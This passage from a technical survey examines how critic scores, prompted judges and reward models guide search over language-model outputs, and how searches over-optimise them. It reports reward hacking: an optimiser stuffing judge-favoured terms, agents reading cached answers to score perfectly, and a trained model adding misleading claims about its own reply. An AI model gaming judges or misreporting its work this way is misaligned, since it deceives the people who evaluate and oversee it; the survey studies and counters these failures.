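Suppose a weak model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and a strong one solves it 50% of the time. Even at the low false-pass rate given earlier for Vicuna-7B, 1.5%, only about 40% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, however many it writes, so the strong model does better with a single attempt. Stroebl and colleagues conclude more generally that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one.

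They also found that the best number of attempts was often fewer than ten. This result depends on counting a wrong program that passes as worse than no program. Each further attempt is then risky, because the model has already failed on the problem and a program that passes is increasingly likely to be wrong.

In 2026, Iyengar found that stronger models have a higher false-pass rate on MBPP+ and CodeContests as well as on HumanEval. He reran 80,403 programs for CodeContests. A search that replaces its critic with tests therefore still needs tests that are hard to pass by accident, and this need grows as the model writing the programs improves.

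### What the experiments covered

| Study | Task and writing model | Critic or check | Search and budget | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Nine agent tasks, Llama-3-8B | Trained PRM, 8B | Best-of-5, or beam search with 25 candidates per step | Greedy attempt, 52.7 | 61.5, or 63.3 with beam search |
| Xia and colleagues | Same | Prompted judge, 8B | Best-of-5 | Greedy attempt, 52.7 | 52.1 |
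| Zainullina and colleagues | 50 software problems, Qwen2.5-72B | Trained PRM, 70B | Lookahead with four actions per step | No critic, 22.8% | 32.4% |
| Nebius | 50 software problems | Prompted and trained reasoning critics, 32B | Best-of-10 | The group's earlier type of critic | Better with the prompted judge, and best after training with a penalty for false approvals |
| Chen and colleagues | Database questions (Spider), CodeLlama-13B | Prompted judge, GPT-3.5 with execution | Tree search | Best-of-5, 67.0% | 66.0% |
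| Zhou and colleagues | Mathematics and programming, models of 6.7B to 72B | Fine-tuned judges, 7B to 70B | Beam search with ten candidates per step | Greedy answer, *h* = 0 | *h* from −0.100 to 0.138, and 0.195 for a 7B PRM |
| Yu and colleagues | GSM8K and MATH, 7B models | Trained PRM and value model, 7B | Beam search, up to 32 paths | Same number of samples | Higher coverage at one path, lower at 32 |
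| Stroebl and colleagues | HumanEval and MBPP | Unit tests | Resampling until a program passes | A stronger model's single attempt | False passes limit accuracy at any budget |

None of the search experiments in the table used a frontier model from 2026. Their writing models had at most 72 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4o, whose size is not public. The more recent experiments by Dalal and colleagues and by Cinquin and colleagues also used small models, with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Iyengar's data covers 26 models, but he studied the choice among finished answers rather than tree search.

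Nearly all of the tasks have an answer or result that a program can check, so the experiments provide little evidence about open-ended plans, such as a research project or an event with many conflicting preferences, where a critic may be the only available signal. Chen and colleagues ran the only study in the table that put an ordinary prompted judge inside a tree search, and the strongest judge they used there was GPT-3.5.

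## How can one tell whether a rising critic score means better work?

When a system returns its highest-scoring plan, that plan's score tends to rise with the number of candidates, whatever the critic measures. In the earlier example of equally good lunch plans, random error alone raised the score. To find out whether the work also improves, a researcher has to measure task success separately, on the same tasks and at the same search budgets.

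### The two-curve test

The researcher needs tasks with a check hidden from both the writing model and the critic, such as a set of unit tests. The system runs at several budgets, say 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates, and returns one piece of work per task at each budget. The researcher records the critic's score for each piece, runs the check on it, and plots both averages against the budget. Aouad and colleagues plot trained reward models this way. They show each reward as a gain over a single answer, divided by a standard deviation so that two different scales fit on one graph.

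If the critic score and the success rate both rise, the critic may be helping, but a search that can check its outcomes also improves just by making more attempts. If the score rises while success stays flat, the critic is rewarding differences that don't affect the result and may be only random error. If success falls, as it did after eight candidates in the earlier numerical example, the search is over-optimising the score. The earlier finding that critic values rose on failed software runs doesn't include a success curve.

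If the success rate rises while the critic score stays flat, this suggests that the scores are already near the top of the critic's scale, or that something else, such as a test result, is guiding the search. If both stay flat, the candidates may be too alike or the tasks too hard, and the researcher can check whether any candidate was correct.

For best-of-N, one pool of checked answers gives the whole success curve. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, take *K* answers to a question and order them from the lowest score to the highest. If *r*ⱼ is 1 when the answer at rank *j* is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the expected success of best-of-N is

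$$V_N = \sum_{j=N}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{K}{N}}\, r_j$$

The fraction is the chance that the answer at rank *j* is the highest-scoring of *N* answers drawn from the pool. Suppose a pool holds four lunch plans and only the one with the second-highest score is correct. The chance of selecting the correct plan is 25% when one plan is drawn, 33% with two, 25% with three and 0% with all four.

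The curve can't extend past the number of candidates in the pool, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating it. A fault that affects only the top 1% of a critic's scores can change success by at most 8 percentage points with eight candidates, but by up to 47 points with 64. A tree search also needs a fresh run at every budget, because the critic's scores influence which candidates the model writes.

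Gui and colleagues applied the method to public data on 13 trained reward models, which score finished answers, and five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving Python programming, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was less accurate than the average answer. With one of these models, success peaked at two answers and had fallen by 5.9 points at 32. With three others, it fell from the first extra answer onwards, by 7.6 to 17.1 points in total. Downturns were therefore uncommon in this data, although 32 answers per prompt are too few to detect one that starts later.

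### Controls

The two curves can show that success rose, but not why. Each control in the table removes or isolates one possible reason.

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same search with a constant score | The search procedure produced the gain without the critic |
| The same search with shuffled scores | Any uneven spread of effort would have produced the gain |
| Best-of-N at equal token cost | The gain came from using more computing |
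| The critic used only on finished answers | Scoring the intermediate steps added nothing |
| Score against success at each depth | The critic is accurate on finished work but not on early steps |
| Tasks that the baseline already solved | Repairs to failed tasks are hiding damage to correct ones |

SPIRAL's "uniform rewards" ablation replaced the critic's scores with a constant. This removes the critic's information, but it also makes MCTS spread its visits more evenly, which changes the shape of the tree. Shuffling the scores avoids much of this problem. The researcher records the scores from an ordinary run and randomly reassigns them among nodes at the same depth, which preserves their range but breaks the link between a score and its plan. The winning score will still rise with the search budget, and that rise is a baseline for judging the rise with the real critic.

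Gui and colleagues tested how much a reward model relies on the question when it ranks answers. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, and a trained reward model, Tulu-3 8B, scored them. The reward model's ranking accuracy was 74% with the right question, 70% with the question hidden and 61% with a question from another problem. Most of its ranking ability therefore did not depend on seeing the question, perhaps because a mathematical solution often restates the problem. The 61% accuracy with the wrong question suggests that part of the score reflects how an answer reads by itself.

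The same experiment shows that a control can mislead. When Gui and colleagues gave the reward model the answers alone, success peaked at four candidates and then fell by 6 points. When they kept the usual conversation format and hid only the question, they found no statistically supported fall. The change of format, rather than the missing question, may therefore have caused much of the first fall.

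When methods are compared at an equal number of tokens, the count has to include every token, including the critic's reasoning and any tool responses that a simulator writes. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that the same agents and tools score higher under best-of-N than in a single attempt, so a gain that seems to come from a new design may come from more search. It helps to run best-of-N twice, once with the critic choosing the answer and once with a majority vote or a random choice. If tree search does no better than best-of-N with the critic choosing, the step scores have added nothing. In Tian and colleagues' results on school arithmetic, using the critic only to choose among finished answers gave nearly all of the improvement.

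A researcher can test the critic at different depths of the tree by having the writing model finish partial solutions from each depth several times without the critic, then comparing each partial solution's success rate with its score. The comparison should be between partial solutions to the same task, because across tasks a critic can look accurate merely by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, as the critic for software agents partly did.

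The last control should count both the failures that the search repairs and the successes that it spoils. Suppose a baseline solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the search repairs 20 of the 40 failures but spoils 8 of the 60 successes. The search then solves 72. A test that covers only the baseline's failures, like SPIRAL's comparison with LATS, would count the 20 repairs but miss the 8 losses. Some of those losses may be due to chance, so the researcher should rerun the baseline to see how many of the 60 it fails the second time.

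A researcher can also check that the test works by planting a known fault in the critic. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants such faults in prompted judges during training. In the lunch task, the researcher could make the critic give extra credit for the phrase "I have confirmed the weather" and see whether the two curves separate.

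### A judge that favoured certain words

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a search over prompts instead of plans. A language model called the optimiser repeatedly rewrites the instructions of agents that review contracts. Prompted judges provide part of the score, and the system keeps a rewrite if the measured pass rate doesn't fall.

In some of these tasks, an agent explains why a contract clause breaks a rule, and a judge compares the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain terms, and the optimiser rewrote the instructions so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise in identifying defects. Only the separate measure of precision distinguishes this rise from a real improvement. The size of the jump is uncertain, because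 both percentages can come from the same cases only if there were 65 of them, and none of Wahi's suites has that many.

Wahi tuned a prompted judge of code quality on 15 code directories, where its scores matched the human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 directories, its scores matched the labels only 51.9% of the time. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but some of it may come from the change from human to model-written labels. Engineers had labelled only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39. If the judge was tuned on those 15, it matched 12 of the 15 human labels and 16 of the 39 model-written ones, or 41%.

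Agents with access to files found cached answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them. The perfect score exposed the cheating because one case had a faulty label that required the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation, which no honest review would do. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's scoring instructions with placeholder text, and the program that read the judge's output silently filled in a 3 for every missing rating. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

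Wahi's remedy is to let fixed rules overrule any language model. The program rejects a proposed change if it adds more than one example, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. It also normally rejects a change that edits more than two instructions. The agents run without access to files, and the optimiser never sees the held-out cases. Each suite also contains a deliberately impossible case, called a canary, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. Over about fifty rounds, these checks and the re-evaluation after each change stopped 13 changes. Six had passed the fixed rules and a language-model reviewer but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

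These checks would probably not stop the preamble of terms the judge favours, because it is a short edit that breaks no format rule and doesn't help the agent pass the canary. Held-out cases would not reveal it either if the same judge scored them, since the judge would reward the same words. Most of the held-out sets also had only four to eight cases, so one case moved the result by 12 to 25 points.

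### Is a second judge enough?

Having another model score the same work is one way to check a judge that favours certain words, though this check can fail. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used the judge's scores to train the writing models, changing their weights, rather than to guide a search. They fine-tuned judges with up to 14 billion parameters to give the rewards, and used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge.

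When the training judge scored answers without reasoning first, its scores rose towards the maximum while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. When the training judge reasoned first, both scores rose. But Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these models and found that it consistently avoided the user's request and added misleading claims about the rules and the quality of its own reply. A researcher who relied on the reference judge's scores would have mistaken this for improvement.

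These outputs also misled GPT-4.1 on a benchmark with different questions and a different scoring method. In creative writing, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the benchmark's baseline about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's prompt to target the pattern, but the judge still missed it.

The reference judge was not independent of the training judge, because it had labelled the training judge's examples. The reasoning judges had also learned from its written reasoning, and when Liu and colleagues left that reasoning out, the reference scores did not keep rising. The link between the judges can't explain why GPT-4.1 was also misled. The misleading outputs appeared only after hundreds of training steps, so a search with fixed weights is less likely to produce them, but a search that uses a model trained this way could select them.

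Additional judges can reveal the errors of a much weaker judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, prompting GPT-4o-mini to mark its answers against a rubric (a list of criteria). Three frontier models from different companies marked the same answers. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

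Yet the three frontier models reversed their verdict when the rubric was removed from the prompt. With the rubric, they preferred answers from the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include, and the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less relevant. A second judge given the same instructions as the first will miss faults in those instructions, so a researcher should also ask it a broader question.

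Taking a vote among many judges helps less than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine prompted judges from seven model families on sentence-reasoning questions that 100 people had each labelled. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ̄, their votes are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on all three datasets. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove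 the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends checking each pairing of judge and evaluated model against known answers.

An auditor that looks for suspicious behaviour may notice reward hacking that a second scorer misses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors in training, reports that an auditing agent with no information about the judge flagged all six runs in which reward hacking had occurred. Six runs are too few to estimate how often the agent would miss reward hacking.

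### Tasks with no checkable outcome

For an essay or an open-ended plan, human ratings can supply the success curve. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) collected such ratings for college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. The same model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, revised each essay five times and was prompted to judge it after each revision. The researchers shuffled the versions and had three people rate each one using the judge's criteria. No rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions, so raters couldn't favor a version merely for being later.

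With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and levelled off, while the human ratings fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Scores from a second copy of GPT-3.5 stayed close to the human ratings, probably because it read each essay without the conversation that led to the revisions. For a tree search, raters should likewise see plans from small and large search budgets in random order, without their scores or the search history.

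Sometimes the critic's score can be checked later against the real outcome. The lunch organiser can save the score on Wednesday and see on Saturday whether the team stayed dry. But only the plan the organiser carries out has an outcome, so the result doesn't show whether the critic rejected a better one. When a mistake would do little harm, the organiser can sometimes carry out a randomly chosen candidate instead. A single outcome also depends on luck, since a garden lunch booked despite a forecast of rain may still be sunny.

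When ratings are expensive, auditors can check a small random sample. If the true success rate is *p* and they check *n* items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 100 items, the standard error is 5 points when *p* is 50% and 4 points when *p* is 80%. The 95% margins are about 9.8 and 7.8 points, so an audit that finds 80 successes is compatible with a true rate between roughly 72% and 88%. Halving the margin takes 400 items. These margins account for sampling error but not for auditors' mistakes.

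When two search budgets are tested on separate samples of 100 tasks and both succeed about 80% of the time, the difference between their success rates has a margin of error of about 11 points. Using the same 100 tasks for both budgets usually reduces this margin. For example, if the larger search solves 15 tasks that the smaller one fails, and fails 5 that the smaller one solves, the gain is 10 points with a margin of about 8.5.

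Auditors should sample the plans that the system returns at each budget, because a random sample of all candidates can miss rare faults. If a random sample of 100 candidates contains no faults, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. In the earlier example, where 2% of plans were impressive mistakes, such a sample would miss them all 13% of the time. But the search with 64 candidates returned such a mistake on 73% of tasks, so auditing ten of the plans it returned would almost certainly find one.

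An audit can give a more precise estimate if a judge scores the items that people don't check and the human labels are used to correct the judge's bias. Kohli cites a proof that this at most halves the number of human labels needed when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. With such a judge, an audit of 100 items is at most as precise as one with 200 human labels, so the margin of error at 80% success falls from 7.8 points to about 5.5 at best.

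## What keeps search from exploiting the critic?

If an audit shows that a search is over-optimising its critic, a designer can change the reward, select less aggressively, change the rule for keeping branches, or improve the critic. Each remedy leaves some errors in place, and researchers have tested several of these remedies only on finished answers, not in tree search.

### Outcomes and milestones

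When a program can check a finished attempt, the result should overrule the critic. If the result is 0 or 1, giving it a weight above one half is enough, and the critic then only decides between plans that both pass or both fail. In the earlier arithmetic experiment, giving zero to every program that wouldn't run stopped the critic from rewarding added prose. This remedy requires one real check per attempt, doesn't correct the check's own errors, and gives no guidance before an attempt ends. Potential-based shaping adds guidance without changing which plan is best, but that guarantee holds only for plans that run to the end.

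Milestones can guide the search earlier. For the lunch, a program could give one reward when the plan has fetched the forecast, another when the chosen venue suits the forecast, and a third when the booking system confirms. These rewards depend on facts that a program can look up.

In *ML-Tool-Bench*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) compared milestones with a prompted judge on 15 contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. The agent had 61 tools and needed 20 or more calls to complete a contest. In LATS, a prompted judge scored each partial attempt. In the milestone version of MCTS, a program inspected the stored data and rewarded the agent for completing each of ten stages, from loading the training data to writing a file of predictions. The cleaning stage, for example, was complete when no missing values remained. Within an attempt, the program rewarded each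 stage only once, and only after all the earlier ones, so the agent couldn't gain more reward by repeating a step.

The table shows medians across the contests for ten runs of each method. The percentile is the agent's position on the contest's public leaderboard, and a valid run is one that produced usable predictions.

| Method | GPT-4o, percentile | GPT-4o, valid runs | GPT-4.1-mini, percentile | GPT-4.1-mini, valid runs |
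|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATS with a prompted judge | 7.17 | 60% | 0 | 20% |
| MCTS, reward for a model or submission only | 7.12 | 60% | 0 | 10% |
| MCTS, reward for each stage | 9.36 | 80% | 14.43 | 70% |
| MCTS, separate search for each stage | 17.10 | 70% | 16.32 | 80% |

With GPT-4.1-mini, stage rewards beat LATS on 12 contests and tied on three. With GPT-4o, they won eight, lost five and tied two, so the advantage is much less certain. Unlike LATS, the MCTS versions also received written explanations when a stage failed. Those explanations can't account for the gain by themselves, because the second version in the table also had them and did no better than LATS.

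The judge was also expensive. Over five contests with GPT-4.1-mini, LATS cost $75 and MCTS with stage rewards cost $19. In one failed LATS run, a branch had already fitted a working model, but the judge gave higher scores to branches that had failed.

The version in the last row of the table owes much of its success to showing the agent only the tools for the current stage, rather than to rewards. When Chittepu and colleagues made all the tools visible on five of the contests, its median percentile fell from 21.10 to 0.

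Milestones have errors too. An agent could pass the cleaning stage by deleting every row with a missing value, including useful rows. A plan that leaves missing values in place for a model that can handle them would earn nothing from that stage onwards. Someone also has to write the checks, which is feasible when every task follows the same ten stages but much harder when requests vary. An agent that wrote ordinary code, without the tools or tree search, beat every method in the table on all six contests where the researchers submitted predictions to Kaggle.

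### A judge as a filter

If no program can check a milestone, a designer might still limit the judge to passing or failing each plan, and use something else to choose among the plans that pass. Search is then no longer rewarded for finding plans with ever higher judge scores. Choosing at random among the passing plans also keeps the success rate from falling as the pool grows, as in the earlier threshold example.

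The arrangement can fail when a second imperfect score ranks the plans that pass. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a safety filter followed by a reward model. They use "safety hacking" to mean that the system returns an unsafe response that passed the filter. This can happen even if the filter classifies nearly every response correctly. Suppose 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. The system then returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates, and 99% of the time with 500.

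One experiment used 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and 256 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama Guard, a trained safety classifier, filtered the responses, and Beaver, a trained reward model, ranked those that passed. A separate trained classifier provided the final safety labels. The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate per prompt to 13.4% with 256.

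Wachi and colleagues split this figure by cause. With 256 candidates, the system had no safe response to choose from in 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7%, it had one but ranked an unsafe response above it. When they kept the filter and responses the same but replaced Beaver with Skywork, another trained reward model, the unsafe share fell to 6.8%. Whether a filter is enough therefore depends on the errors of the reward model that scores responses after it.

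They also tested a way to limit how far the second score can concentrate the choice. Let κ be the share of unsafe responses among those that pass, and let *C* measure concentration, with 1 meaning a random pick from everything that passes. The chance of returning an unsafe response is then at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

This limit doesn't depend on the number of candidates, but it can be loose. With κ at 9% and *C* at 2, the limit is 38%. In the experiment with Beaver, a selection rule built on this idea stayed closer to the random baseline than top-score selection did. With Skywork, the rule did worse than top-score selection, returning unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, because top-score selection already favoured safe ones. The theory assumes independent samples, so it doesn't cover beam search or MCTS.

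### How many candidates to compare

A designer can also keep the critic and compare fewer candidates. The difficulty is finding the number at which success peaks. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turn this into an equation for best-of-N. They replace each score with its percentile *u*, which runs from 0 for the writing model's lowest-scoring answers to 1 for its highest. If r(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile *u*, the average true quality of the best-scoring of *n* answers is

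$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n\,u^{\,n-1}\, du$$

As *n* grows, the factor *n*uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on percentiles close to 1, so the system comes to depend on r(u) at the very top of the scale.

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem shows that as selection gets stronger, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. Quality can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so the result is narrower than the theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", suggests. It covers a class of methods, including best-of-N, in which stronger selection shifts the choice smoothly towards higher scores.

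The theorem also claims too much as stated, because it allows any bounded, non-negative true quality. Take r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, so that quality rises with the score for most of the range, drops near the top and recovers at the very top. The integral is then

$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+10} + \frac{n}{n+100}$$

This rises to 0.55 at four candidates, falls to 0.45 at 25 and climbs above 0.9 at 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The claim of a single change holds if r(u) itself changes direction at most once. That is plausible for many critics, but a designer has to check it.

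Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point in four steps. The designer collects answers with both a critic score and a true score, and converts the critic scores to percentiles. The program then estimates how much true quality would change with a slightly larger *n*, and solves for the *n* at which that change is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du = 0$$

The lunch example with a few impressive mistakes shows how this works. In order of score, the bottom 68% of plans are plainly wrong, the next 30% are correct, and the top 2% are impressive mistakes. The equation reduces to

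$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.68}\right)^{n} = \frac{\ln 0.68}{\ln 0.98}$$

which gives *n* ≈ 8.1. That matches the peak at eight candidates in the earlier table.

HedgeTune can also tune λ in soft best-of-*n*, which draws an answer at random from the candidates with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-*n*. The designer can keep a large pool and lower λ until favoring the critic's top-scored answers no longer does harm.

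Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a trained reward model whose top scores they had reversed. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once the pool reached about 50 responses. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which supplied the true scores. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. When the small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the critic.

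The main difficulty is that tuning requires true scores. The realistic test had them for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, which no team of human raters could supply. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using scores from a prompted judge or a larger reward model instead. Tuning would then select the setting that this second critic scores highest, and the second critic can be exploited in the same way as the first.

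Like a small audit, a small sample of true scores can miss rare mistakes that the critic scores highly. In the lunch example, the estimated curve would then never fall, so the designer would choose the largest pool available.

These experiments covered finished answers from independent samples. For a tree search, the designer would need to run the search again at each width, as in the two-curve test.

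### How often to call the critic

In a beam search, the designer can also reduce the number of selections. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, vary this with *g*, the number of steps between checks. The search scores its candidates and keeps the best few. The writing model then extends each survivor by *g* − 1 steps without any check, and the search branches again with one more step. This is ordinary beam search when *g* = 1 and best-of-N when *g* equals the length of a whole solution.

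Suppose a solution has 12 steps, and the search keeps four paths with four continuations each. Checking every step takes 192 critic scores and 192 generated steps. Checking every third step takes 64 scores and 96 generated steps, because the search generates the unchecked steps only for the four paths it kept. Checking less often also gives the critic fewer chances to discard every viable path. If each selection has a 95% chance of keeping at least one, the search still has a viable path after 12 selections 54% of the time, and after four selections 81% of the time. However, a bad step can now have two more steps built on it before the critic scores the result.

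Chen and colleagues used trained PRMs and found that the best interval between checks depends on the model writing the solution. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did best with a check every third step, scoring about four points above its best result with a check at every step. A general 3-billion-parameter model did best with a check at every step, and a specialised 1.5-billion-parameter model with a check every second step. Checking the 1.5-billion-parameter model only every fourth step made its results worse.

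The best frequency of checks also depends on problem difficulty, though the evidence conflicts on how. Within MATH-500, harder problems needed more frequent checks. On AIME, an American school competition with still harder problems, all three models tended to do better with fewer checks, given enough computing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the PRM's step scores may be less reliable on AIME, which would make frequent selection riskier.

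They then chose the interval separately for each level of difficulty. With 256 generations per problem, the method solved 90.8% of MATH-500, compared with 88.8% for beam search and 87.2% for best-of-N. But they had picked the intervals using the test problems themselves. With intervals picked on separate problems, the method solved 90.4%, which reduced its lead over best-of-N from 3.6 points to 3.2, and it used about 41% less compute than either of the other methods.

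DVTS, a rival method that searches several separate trees to keep the solutions diverse, reached 89.5%. On 500 problems, a single accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the lead over DVTS may be due to chance. The study measured accuracy but not whether critic scores rose on wrong solutions. Fewer checks probably reduce exploitation of the critic, but the results don't show that this is why accuracy improved.

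### Keeping candidates that differ

In the earlier beam example, four copies of a false claim about the weather scored 0.95 each and pushed every viable plan out of the beam. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* addresses this problem with maximin search, a selection rule that avoids filling the beam with near-copies, on the assumption that the PRM makes similar errors on similar partial solutions.

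At each selection, the search does the following:

1. The writing model extends the surviving partial solutions, and the PRM scores every candidate.
2. The program represents each candidate as a list of numbers, such as the PRM's internal state after reading it, and measures the distance *d* between every pair.
3. It converts each distance to a similarity k = exp(−γd²), which is 1 for identical candidates and close to 0 for very different ones. The typical distance between pairs sets γ.
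4. It looks for the group *S* of *m* candidates with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i\in S} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} k_{ij}}$$

where *s*ᵢ is the PRM's score for candidate *i* and *B* reflects how wrong the PRM might be. The second term is the largest total error that the group could contain if the errors vary smoothly between similar candidates. The search therefore maximises the group's worst-case value, which gives the method its name.

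The square root equals *m* for *m* identical candidates and √*m* for *m* unrelated ones. Suppose the beam has four places and *B* is 0.5. Keeping all four copies of the false claim gives 3.80 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.80. Keeping one copy and three unrelated viable plans that score 0.8 each gives 3.35 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.35. The search therefore keeps the three viable plans, although each scores lower than the copy it replaces.

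Finding the best group exactly would mean comparing a huge number of combinations. Instead, the program solves a series of simpler approximate problems and keeps the group that scores best on the original formula. This needs no training and no more model calls than ordinary beam search.

According to the paper's abstract, maximin search improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the alternatives, including methods that score only finished solutions, in 14 of 16 settings. The comparison with the alternatives is more informative, because ordinary PRM-guided search is a weak baseline that often loses to best-of-N.

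The protection depends on the assumption that errors are smooth. A PRM that overrates a false claim wherever it appears fits this assumption if its internal state places the plans containing that claim close together. If two plans share the false claim but differ in most other ways, the program may treat them as unrelated and keep both. The paper also proves that selecting by the highest score becomes riskier over many steps, but the proof assumes independent random errors of equal size, which are not the kind the new rule guards against.

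Choosing *B* is another weak point. The program can calculate *B* from the PRM's measured errors if it has reference scores. Otherwise, it uses the largest change in the PRM's scores within a solution, which measures how unsteady the PRM is. A PRM that gives a false claim 0.95 at every step looks steady, so *B* can be too small when it matters most.

The rule also has no effect when the search keeps only one candidate, because the second term is then the same for every choice. The rule can keep a viable plan in the search until the end, but the system still needs another way to recognise that plan among the finished ones.

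### Going back up the tree

Even a diverse beam can't recover a plan it has dropped. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, let the search undo its steps at random. Their method treats the tree as a map on which the search wanders. From a partial solution *s*, it can go back one step or forward to a continuation *s′*, with chances in proportion to

$$\text{back: } \hat v(s) \qquad\qquad \text{forward: } \pi(s' \mid s)\,\hat v(s')$$

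where v̂ is the critic's score and π(s′|s) is the probability that the writing model proposes that continuation. When the continuations look worse than the partial solution did, the search becomes more likely to retreat.

Suppose the writing model opens the lunch plan with either the forecast request or the garden booking, with equal probability. The forecast request has a 0.6 chance of leading to a correct finish, and the critic scores it 0.6, but the garden booking has only a 0.1 chance and the critic scores it 0.8. A search that samples openings in proportion to these scores and never goes back picks the garden booking 57% of the time. If it then writes one ending, it succeeds 31% of the time, compared with 35% if it had ignored the critic.

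Now suppose the search can go back, and an outcome check scores finished plans 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. From the garden booking, the weight on going back is 0.8 and the weight on a correct ending is 0.1, so the search goes back 89% of the time. From the forecast request, both weights are 0.6, so it finishes half the time. The critic's mistake about the garden adds some steps but no longer decides the result.

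If the search runs long enough, the time it spends at each finished plan is proportional to the plan's final score times the probability that the model writes that plan. The scores of unfinished plans cancel out, much as potentials do in reward shaping. They still affect how long the search takes, because the search will rarely enter any viable opening if the critic scores them all near zero.

The method does not correct errors in the final scores. If the critic also scores finished plans, the search returns each kind of plan in proportion to both its share and its score. In the example with impressive mistakes, only about 3% of the returned plans would be impressive mistakes, but 57% would be plainly wrong, because a score of 0.5 gives plainly wrong plans too much weight. The method therefore suits tasks with a reliable check at the end. Rohatgi and colleagues report that, with trained critics,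 it did better than simpler sampling methods on synthetic and language tasks. It takes more steps than a one-way search and works only where the program can return to an earlier state.

### Averages and ensembles

The remaining option is to improve the critic. Averaging repeated scores from one critic reduces only its random error, but averaging scores from several critics can also reduce systematic error if they make different mistakes. At the error correlation that Kohli measured among nine prompted judges, averaging all nine would remove only about a third of the typical error, compared with two thirds if their errors were independent. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that reduction above about 37%.

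An average can also let one very high score outweigh the other critics' low scores. Taking the lowest score avoids this, because a bad plan then needs a high score from every critic. Suppose two more critics score the lunch plans, and each independently overrates half of the impressive mistakes. Only a quarter of these mistakes, or 0.5% of all plans, would still get a high score from all three. The peak success rate would rise from 81% with eight candidates to 93% with 12. If all three critics overrate the same plans, the success rate doesn't improve. Taking the lowest score also means that one critic's mistakenly low score is enough to reject a correct plan.

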